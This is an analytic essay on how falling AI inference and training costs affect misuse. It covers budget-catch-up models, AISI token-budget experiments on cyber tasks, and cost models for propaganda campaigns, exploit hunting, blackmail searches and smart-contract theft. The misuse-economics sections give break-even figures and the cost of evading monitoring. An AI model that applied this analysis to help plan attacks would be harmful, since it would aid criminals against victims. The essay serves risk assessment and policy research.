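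The inference version matters more for misuse. Here the user never trains anything and pays a fixed $10⁻⁸ per token, or one cent per million tokens. Since larger models cost more per token, a fixed price limits the size of the model the user can run. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this affordable size grows 9-fold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the computing for a well-trained model grows with the square of its size. If P₀ is the affordable size at the start, the effective training computing behind the user's model after t years is roughly proportional to

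E(t) = 2.8ᵗ · (9ᵗ · P₀)²

which grows about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the frontier. The user's loss is then

loss(t) = max( L₀ + A · E(t)^(−α), frontier loss )

The maximum applies because nobody can run a better model than the best one in existence. On these assumptions, the gap in effective computing between the frontier and the model a user can afford shrinks about 16-fold a year. A user who starts with a millionth of the frontier's effective computing would catch up in about five years, and could then run the world's best model for a cent per million tokens.

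Actual prices are far from that. In late 2026 some flagship models cost $50 per million output tokens. The mismatch probably comes from the 9-fold rate, which is based on the falling price of matching older models' scores. The model applies this rate to ever larger sizes, including the newest flagship, and then squares it. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula counts some of the improvement in training methods twice, though they expect the effect to be small.

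A fixed price per token also leaves out the number of tokens a task takes, and reasoning models improved largely by using more of them. Gundlach and colleagues reply that extra inference may just substitute for extra training. If doubling one makes up for halving the other, developers who spend more on longer reasoning run into the same diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure about models that learn from their own attempts at problems instead of from human text, because such models can acquire skills that the text never contained.

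The price data as of 2025 fit the prediction that small budgets would catch up. On a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gap between the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price was widest in 2023 and 2024, then narrowed sharply. Comparing models by size, as a stand-in for training budget, gave inconclusive results, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

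Cheaper models take longer to catch up on long tasks. If a job needs p correct steps in a row and each succeeds with probability s, the whole job succeeds with probability sᵖ, so small differences in s compound. In calculations for jobs that need two or five correct exam answers, the best models keep their advantage for longer than on single questions. An attack that needs many correct steps may therefore stay out of reach of small budgets for some time after cheap models do well on each step.

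### Average error and nines of reliability

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that the catching-up result depends on the kind of measure used. An exam score can't go above 100%, so good models are bound to converge on that limit, but many things people want from AI have no such maximum.

They write performance as a function P(C) that never falls as effective computing C grows. A measure is meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

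P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and "mighty" if the gap persists. Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers climb towards the same limit. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided its growth is reasonably regular. That is extraordinarily slow. Even for log log C itself the gap never closes, but settles at the constant log(log b / log a). In practice, then, small budgets catch up on measures that have a maximum and mostly fail to on those that don't.

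The same ability can often be measured either way. Reliability, for example, can be measured by the error rate, which can't fall below zero, or by the number of "nines" (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), which has no upper limit. If the error rate falls in proportion to C^(−α), the number of nines rises linearly with log C, and the developer whose computing grows faster pulls further ahead on this measure each year. The table below applies this relationship to two developers who both start with a 10% error rate, using the growth rates from *Meek Models*.

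| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, fixed budget | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| Error rate, frontier | 0.17% | 0.003% |
| Difference in accuracy | 1.0 points | 0.14 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 7 to 1 | 52 to 1 |

The difference in accuracy would soon be too small to notice on single questions but would become more and more noticeable on long projects. If each step fails independently with probability ε, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. After ten years, that is about 58 steps for the fixed-budget model and more than 400 for the frontier model.

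For a plan of fixed length, though, the gap closes. On a 20-step plan, the two models succeed 78% and 97% of the time after ten years, and 97% and 99.9% after twenty. Fogelson and colleagues therefore distinguish between two kinds of danger. Some harms become largely possible once a model crosses a fixed level of capability, such as being able to reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon. Many small developers may eventually reach such a level. The richest can stay ahead where the danger depends on a quantity with no obvious maximum, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, or on the opponent, as when an attacker has to adapt to active defenders.

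However, a lasting gap only delays a poorer user in reaching a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They start the frontier developer and the fixed-budget developer level at GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the frontier's horizon double every seven months. At their growth rates, the fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. The frontier reaches a one-hour horizon after just under two years and the fixed-budget developer after about 3.6, a lag of 1.6 years. For a four-hour horizon, the lag is about 2.6 years. At these rates, the gap in horizon grows without limit, and the fixed-budget developer waits longer after the frontier to reach each higher threshold.

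These results are about training budgets. For two users of the same model with different inference budgets, the evidence suggests that the poorer one does catch up, even on some measures without a maximum. Extra inference eventually stops improving play in several board games, and METR's time horizon shows sharply diminishing returns to it. Where a user can try repeatedly and check each answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts often follows

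success(k) ≈ e^(−c · k^(−d))

with c and d positive, so it approaches 100% for rich and poor users alike as k grows. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when one user has both a better model and more inference, which is the usual position of a rich user.

### Toby Ord on costs that recur with every use

If models improve mainly by reasoning for longer, some of the cost of progress moves from the developer to the user. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of customers, but each use of the model adds an inference cost. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argues that AI was moving in this direction. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to Ord, RL added only about 1% to the training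 cost of the first reasoning models. Most of the improvement came from having the models reason for about 30 times longer, which raised the cost of using them at that level by about the same factor.

Ord then compares increasing inference with increasing RL training. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score of OpenAI's first reasoning model from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL training raised the score only half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much RL training. Increasing RL added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny part of it, but by mid-2025 xAI was already using about as much compute for RL as for the rest of training. Another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers will have to rely mostly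 on more inference.

In a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tries to measure the consequences. He took a METR chart of how each agent's time horizon grows with spending, and divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work replaced. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour at its most efficient point and $13 where its curve began to flatten. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, nearly three times the $120 for a human engineer. If that pattern continues, record-setting models will at first be too expensive for practical use, and forecasts based on METR's headline trend will predict capabilities earlier than ordinary users can afford them.

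The chart is weak evidence for this. It covers few models, and Ord notes that METR seems to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, expensive model. The method may also exaggerate the hourly cost. An agent's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and these need a large budget. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon makes ordinary tasks look more expensive than they are. Long tasks also cost more because they involve more work, so the cost per task can rise while the cost per hour stays the same. An employer would care about the cost per hour, but a misuser with $100 has to pay for the whole task.

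### Open and stolen weights

Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) had already described how expensive inference would affect access. Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. If training stops growing while the inference behind the best results grows 100-fold, the stolen model becomes a smaller part of what the thief needs. Likewise, users can download an open-weight model for free but may not be able to afford the long reasoning that makes it dangerous. Ord therefore expects a shift to inference to make open-weight models both less useful and less risky.

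*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version published eight months later for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says only that the shift would "somewhat" reduce these risks, and adds a case in which it would increase them. Some misusers want to do very few tasks, such as getting the information they need for a chemical or biological weapon. They can spend heavily on each task, so a weaker model with much more inference may be enough. A model that normally costs five cents a task would cost $500 with 10,000 times the inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, that increase could make it perform like a model trained with about 1,000 times as much computing.

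Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much inference to compensate, which is close to Ord's figure for the exchange rate. He also finds that models with more training score higher at every inference budget, and that larger models have a greater advantage on hard, long tasks. Ord adds that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a few orders of magnitude. The misuser with a weak model and $500 would therefore do best on a short problem whose answer is easy to check.

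The effect of inference costs depends on the type of misuse. A fraud operation that sends millions of messages pays for inference on every one, so a 100-fold increase in price would affect it immediately. Someone who needs a handful of correct answers might hardly notice the increase, and would gain from having more models capable enough to provide them.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed with much of his argument, including that new and harder tasks often need longer output, which someone must pay for at every use, but it objected that the price doesn't stay high. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the price of reaching that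 score fell less than the token count did, but it was still about a third as much after eight months.

That is about 5.2-fold a year, at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold that Epoch AI gave as a rough general trend. Epoch AI uses the example of software that AI can first build for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls 5.2-fold each year, it is still about $1,850 after two years, and a user with $500 would have to wait another nine or ten months.

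Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure for RL. Ord had read it mainly from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one much smaller-scale experiment, an improved method more than doubled the slope. If RL is more productive than Ord estimated, developers can put more of the cost into training, and users pay less.

Ord is describing the cost of each new record and Epoch AI what happens to that cost afterwards, and the access-lag formula shows how the two trends combine. Suppose the first cost of each new threshold is k times higher for every year that passes, and the cost of each threshold then falls r-fold a year. With a fixed budget, the access lag grows by ln(k)/ln(r) years each year, and the user's progress relative to the frontier is

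speed = ln(r) / (ln(r) + ln(k))

The 55% in Fogelson and colleagues' example comes from the same kind of ratio. If the cost of setting a record rises threefold a year and the cost of matching it then falls 13-fold a year, the user moves at about 70% of the frontier's speed, and the lag grows by about five months for each year of frontier progress. If the first cost rises 18-fold a year, the top of the range in *The Price of Progress*, and the second falls only 5-fold, the user moves at 36% of the frontier's speed, and the lag grows by almost two years for each year of frontier progress. Epoch AI is right that no capability threshold stays expensive for long at these rates, but a user with a fixed budget can still fall further behind the newest abilities every year, as Ord's argument implies.

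Epoch AI's own caveat is a more serious problem for the formula. It expects that models below some number of parameters are too small for strong general work as agents, however well they are distilled. It also says that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to real tasks. If there is a minimum size, the cost of an ability falls quickly until the smallest adequate model is in use, and then mainly as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that point comes at $500 a task, and the cost then falls only at the 1.4-fold yearly rate of hardware. A user who can spend $100 a task would wait nearly five more years, instead of the roughly seven and a half months the formula predicts at 13-fold a year.

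## Experiments that vary how much a model may spend

The arguments that small budgets catch up all rest on assumptions about how capability rises with spending, which researchers can measure by running the same models on the same tasks under different spending limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has run the largest tests of this kind. In these tests, recent models achieve much more with a large budget than with a small one, especially in cybersecurity. New generations improve mainly by solving tasks that earlier models could not solve within the limits tested.

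### Accuracy and cost before 2026

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that an agent's score means little without its cost, because anyone can raise a score by paying for more attempts. They reran several published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple strategies, such as calling the same model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. A version of this retry strategy that made each new attempt a little more random was about as accurate as the best agent, and one of the published agents cost more than 50 times as much as that version.

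Retrying can solve many more problems when a test shows which answers work. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues accept that scientists comparing models may prefer to leave out dollar costs because prices change. Someone choosing a system to use, such as a misuser, needs those costs.

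Spending more did not always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The most expensive model was on the cost-capability frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. The newest models tested dated from August 2025.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

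AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models began to benefit more from larger budgets in November 2025. Many earlier models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so spending more on them mostly didn't improve results. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

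At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If that run used its full allowance, it cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, far below what flagship models charge for output. This is probably because an agent mostly rereads earlier text, which providers bill at the lower input price. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 turns instead. Its average costs ranged from under $1 a run on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

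The budget that solves the most tasks is not the one that solves them most cheaply. Irregular measures cost per success, the equivalent of cost-of-pass for a whole set of tasks. On difficult challenges, this cost first fell and then rose as the budget grew. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose successes first appear at a budget b₀, and each doubling then adds the same amount to the success rate, so that the rate at budget b is a · ln(b/b₀). If most attempts fail and use up the whole budget, the cost per success is proportional to

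b / ln(b/b₀)

This is lowest at about 2.7 times b₀. With a larger budget, the extra spending on failed attempts outweighs the extra successes.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller budget and about 167 million with the larger one. Many short attempts therefore seem cheaper per success, unless they succeed only on the easy tasks. A misuser who needs one particular hard task done may have to pay for long attempts.

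AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in human working time, using METR's time horizon, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the apparent pace of progress also depends on the budget.

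Longer tasks need more tokens even when an agent wastes none, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. In these runs, an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work.

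### The same budgets across seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and Harvard then tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued.

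The table compares average scores at the budget typical of published evaluations with scores at the much larger budget in this experiment. The score at the usual budget is the final score minus the average gain. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Score at usual budget | Score at tested budget | Points per tenfold increase |
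|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M tokens | 10M | 50.8% | 62.5% | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 64.4% | 65.7% | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 29.8% | 41.7% | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 67.0% | 67.3% | 1.0 |

Scores on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose only 1.3 points in total, but the budget grew by little more than a third and scores were still climbing, while those on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, had almost levelled off. On the fifth benchmark, HealthBench, which tests medical advice, scores rose by only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

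McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope at the largest budget is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench but had flattened on HealthBench within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened earlier than most of the newer ones.

They also included existing AISI results on cybersecurity. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had tried 71 separate cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. Five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Folkerts and colleagues used in their 2026 study of multi-step cyber attacks. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below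 30 million tokens.

At 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still making progress on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it could not do the later steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for Folkerts and colleagues' original runs, so inference for a simulated attack of this length costs little.

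Results also depend on how the token budget is divided, since the same number of tokens can go to one long attempt or ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts did better once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, they did better only once it passed a point somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro only above 23 million. For long practical tasks, a user with a small budget would usually do better to make one long attempt.

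### Greater reach and greater efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that older models could not or by succeeding more often on tasks they sometimes solved. It can also solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these changes separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is its success rate on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them. The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

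| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

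Reach grew on all six benchmarks, and on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench it grew most among the hard tasks. Efficiency improved on only four benchmarks, but it improved a great deal on the cyber tasks. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, which was released a year earlier. These results are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

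A 60–75% cut in tokens in a year is a 2.5- to 4-fold improvement, much less than the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI measured. The two results don't conflict, because McFadyen and colleagues counted tokens, not dollars, and almost all their models were flagships. A small new model may do an old flagship's work for much less money, and this experiment would not detect that.

When reach grows, no single figure can describe how much cheaper a capability has become. Take two invented models whose scores depend on spending x, in dollars per task:

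old model: s(x) = 40x / (x + 2)

new model: s(x) = 80x / (x + 5)

However much the user spends, the old model stays below 40% and the new one below 80%. Solving each equation for x gives the cost of a target score:

| Target score | Old model | New model | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.67 | $0.71 | 7% higher |
| 20% | $2.00 | $1.67 | 1.2-fold fall |
| 30% | $6.00 | $3.00 | 2-fold fall |
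| 38% | $38.00 | $4.52 | 8.4-fold fall |
| 60% | Out of reach | $15.00 | Undefined |

An analyst could report from these two curves that capability had become slightly more expensive, or more than eight times cheaper. At a budget of $1, both models score 13.3%, so a test at that budget would show no progress. At $50, the new model scores 73% and the old one 38%.

The largest measurable price fall is for scores just below the old model's maximum, because its last few points were extremely expensive. This may be another reason Roodman and Bye found that prices fell fastest for newly reached scores. A dangerous ability that the old model couldn't reach has no earlier price to compare with, and past price falls on easier tasks don't show what that ability will cost at first.

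Real models also differ in how much they gain from extra spending. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on 161 general tasks, raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%. On the accounting tasks described earlier, Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 had a slight lead at the $50 limit but cost an average of $32.36 per attempt, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1.

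The software that directs a model can also change how much its performance improves with spending. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a way of organising long automated research. On each of four engineering tasks, this method was behind the best competing method after a quarter of the token budget but ahead by the end, so anyone comparing them at the smaller budget would have chosen a method that did worse with the full one.

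### Trading training for inference

Running more inference on a weaker model can partly replace access to a stronger one. Ruiloba Portilla estimates from GPQA Diamond that a model trained with a tenth as much computing needs about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) more inference to match the stronger model. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much computing used 1.6 million, which is only about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude) as many. Both figures are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

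Using a weaker model should increase cost by less than it increases token use, because weaker models are usually smaller and cheaper per token. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size. If the price per token is proportional to size, using 14 to 25 times as many tokens would cost roughly four to eight times as much. That increase would be modest for a few tasks but serious for an operation that runs constantly.

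Ruiloba Portilla grouped model releases by half-year and found that scores level off in every group as tokens increase, although the number of tokens models can use productively has grown on most benchmarks. The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. He compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with about a ninth as much computing. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra inference as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of tool use that he suggests may be easier.

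This evidence is weaker than AISI's because most of it compares published runs of different models. Benchek and colleagues found that, within any one budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, because hard tasks take more tokens. Raising the budget for the same tasks still raised scores. Similar hidden differences could distort a comparison between models that vary in age and design as well as training. Ruiloba Portilla also had to rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and he didn't study repeated attempts with a check on each answer.

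### From laboratory budgets to real misusers

Success is easier to check in these experiments than in many real plans. Every model in the cyber tests received confirmation when it succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Even the 9.3 overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, including ones the model later replaced. An attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but someone following instructions for a biological weapon may have no quick way to check the result.

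The targets were also artificial. The 71 cyber tasks were isolated puzzles with known solutions, and the corporate network was a simulation. A real attacker also has to find a suitable target and avoid alerting its defenders.

Specialists prepared these tests and gave the models suitable tools, so a novice might get less from the same budget. A skilled operator might get more, since McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple and regard their results as a lower bound.

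All the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to AISI for testing. None was open-weight, so the results don't show how far a misuser could get by spending more on a model that anyone can download.

The low cost of a run on short tasks can also be misleading, because much longer projects need far larger budgets. At AISI's average of $10 per run, $100 would pay for about ten runs on short cyber tasks. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $1.20 per million tokens, a single attempt of that size would cost $1,200, not counting the other costs of an attack.

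## Studies of what misuse costs and how much of it is inference

Inference is only part of what an attack costs. A misuser who is after money has reason to make an attempt when

p × G > I + K

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain, I is the inference bill and K is every other cost. K includes labour and skill, servers and accounts, materials, the risk of arrest, and the effort of getting a model to help despite its safeguards. A misuser who wants to cause harm for its own sake may expect no gain in dollars. For them the question is whether they can raise I + K at all.

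Cheaper inference lowers only I. If inference makes up a share f of the total and its price falls r-fold, the total falls to 1 − f + f/r of what it was. Take two invented operations that cost $10,000 each and would bring in $20,000 if they worked:

| | Mostly inference | Mostly other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Other costs | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Total after a 13-fold price fall | $1,692 | $9,077 |
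| Total after a second 13-fold fall | $1,053 | $9,006 |
| Chance of success needed at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance needed after the first fall | 8.5% | 45% |

After a year of prices falling at Epoch AI's rate, the first operation is worth trying even if it fails nine times in ten, but the second is almost as hard to justify as before.

A misuser can also move work from K to I by having a model do what a person used to do. This depends on what models can do reliably, and the price then determines whether it is worth doing. Estimates of misuse costs therefore have to include both the labour that a model replaces and the inference it uses.

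### Influence operations

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated how much propagandists would save by using a language model to write their social media posts. His estimates of wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Across these ranges, a post written by hand costs $0.44 on average. A 40-token post from GPT-4 cost about a quarter of a cent at the time, and Musser assumed a cost of up to 2.4 cents per post for propagandists who run their own model.

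He assumed that a person checks every draft. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster checking is than writing, u the share of drafts that are usable, and c the inference cost of a draft. The model then saves money if

(w / (αL) + c) / u < w / L

Because c is so small, this condition is roughly α > 1/u. If a person can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, about one draft in four has to be usable to break even. Musser let α vary from 2 to 10 and found an average break-even point of 25% usable drafts, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of its writing costs.

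At the midpoints of his ranges, checking a draft costs 6.1 cents and generating it costs about 1 cent. A usable post costs 9.4 cents, and a 13-fold fall in the price of inference would lower that to 8.2 cents. A model good enough to post without review would save far more, because nobody would have to be paid to check drafts. Even then, running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts.

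Musser also modelled the effect of monitoring. A company that hosts a model can look for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a propagandist's own computer. He assumed getting around each closure takes a worker half an hour to two hours, which costs $6.84 on average. If the only available model is hosted and 75% of its drafts are usable, the propagandist goes back to writing by hand once the company detects about 4% of drafts.

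With an open-weight alternative, the propagandist keeps using the hosted model only while

P × λ < (w / (αL) + c) × (u₁ − u₂) / u₂

where λ is the chance of detection per draft, P is the cost of each detection, and u₁ and u₂ are the usable shares for the hosted and the open model. If the open model is 90% as good, the right-hand side comes to about a cent. Detecting roughly one draft in 500 is then enough to make the propagandist switch, but the campaign continues. At most, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, compared with up to about $3.5 million when there is no open model to switch to.

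Better open-weight models affect this choice a great deal, because they narrow the gap between u₁ and u₂. Cheaper inference hardly matters, because c is a small part of the sum. However, the wage data come from a few reports on one country, and Musser doubts that propagandists always minimise costs. Russian operations, for example, made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed.

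### Smaller and more individual targets

Criminals usually attack popular software, because finding a flaw takes expensive work that pays off only across many victims. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. If that cost is $1,000 and the average victim brings in 25 cents, the attacker needs 4,000 victims to break even. If a model does all the work and its price falls 13-fold, the attacker needs only about 300. Carlini and colleagues argue that this puts a lot of little-used software at risk, because neither criminals nor security researchers have had much reason to examine it.

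The researchers tested the idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported possible flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, including three serious ones. Inference cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, which they considered too much for such small targets. At a thirteenth of the price, inference would cost about $7 per serious flaw.

But the researchers had to check all 54 reports themselves, because the model could not. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and needs half an hour per report, checking costs $1,620, six times as much as the inference. Cheaper inference would therefore reduce the combined cost only slightly, while a model that could confirm its own findings would remove most of it.

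The same reasoning applies after a break-in. Ransomware attackers typically make much the same threat to every victim, because studying each one takes too much human time. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. Finding material for blackmail took a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars for the mail of 150 employees, or perhaps $20 to $50 a person. Few victims would be worth that much to a criminal who attacks people indiscriminately, but many more would be if the price fell to $2 to $4.

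Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall far enough, and a model 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was already better at finding the passwords. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends the argument to agents that adapt to each system they enter. Once such an attack runs without human help, most of the cost of adding another victim is inference.

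### The cost of each phase of an attack

A large attack on a well-defended organisation has many phases besides finding a flaw. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging a model by how much it reduces the cost of each phase. They compare this to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a basket of typical goods, and evaluators would track the cost of a set of typical attacks, updating the set as attackers change their methods. For the most expensive phases, evaluators would measure how much time a model saves, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

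To find the expensive phases, they asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. The experts estimated days of work and direct expenses, and the researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year. On average, the costs divided as follows:

| Phase | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Preparing malware and other tools | 36% |
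| Studying the target | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% |
| Delivering the malware | 8% |
| Controlling it remotely | 6% |
| Installing it | 3% |

No phase accounts for most of the cost, so making one phase cheaper has a limited effect on the total. If AI prepared the tools for free, the attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If AI made the two largest phases 13 times cheaper, the attack would still cost 49% as much. To cut the total cost tenfold, AI would have to make more than 97% of the work 13 times cheaper. The experts' estimates are for skilled staff on Google's pay, and a criminal group may pay much less for labour.

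Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 security challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the model gave attackers no breakthrough capability. They reported these results as success rates and gave no dollar figure for what the model would save an attacker. Later experiments have measured costs more directly.

### Smart contracts

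A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically, so a flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used simulations to measure what an AI attacker would earn and spend. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. It found two flaws it could exploit.

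The whole search cost $3,476 in inference, or $1.22 per contract. Exploiting the two flaws brought in $3,694 of simulated money, a profit of $109 per flaw. In the break-even formula, the chance of success was 2 in 2,849 and the average gain was $1,847, so the expected gain per contract was $1.30, against an inference cost of $1.22. This calculation leaves out the researchers' time and the risk of arrest that a real thief would face. Counting any of that time or risk would probably have turned the profit into a loss.

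At a thirteenth of the price, the same search would cost $267 and make a profit of more than $3,400. At $1.22 per contract, $100 pays for 82 attempts, with about a 6% chance of finding at least one flaw. At 9.4 cents per contract, it pays for more than 1,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 53%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two successes. Attackers would also compete for the same money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

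Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful attack also fell by 70.2% over about six months, so the same number of tokens would produce about 3.4 times as many successes. (A chart caption in the article gives a fall of 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many.)

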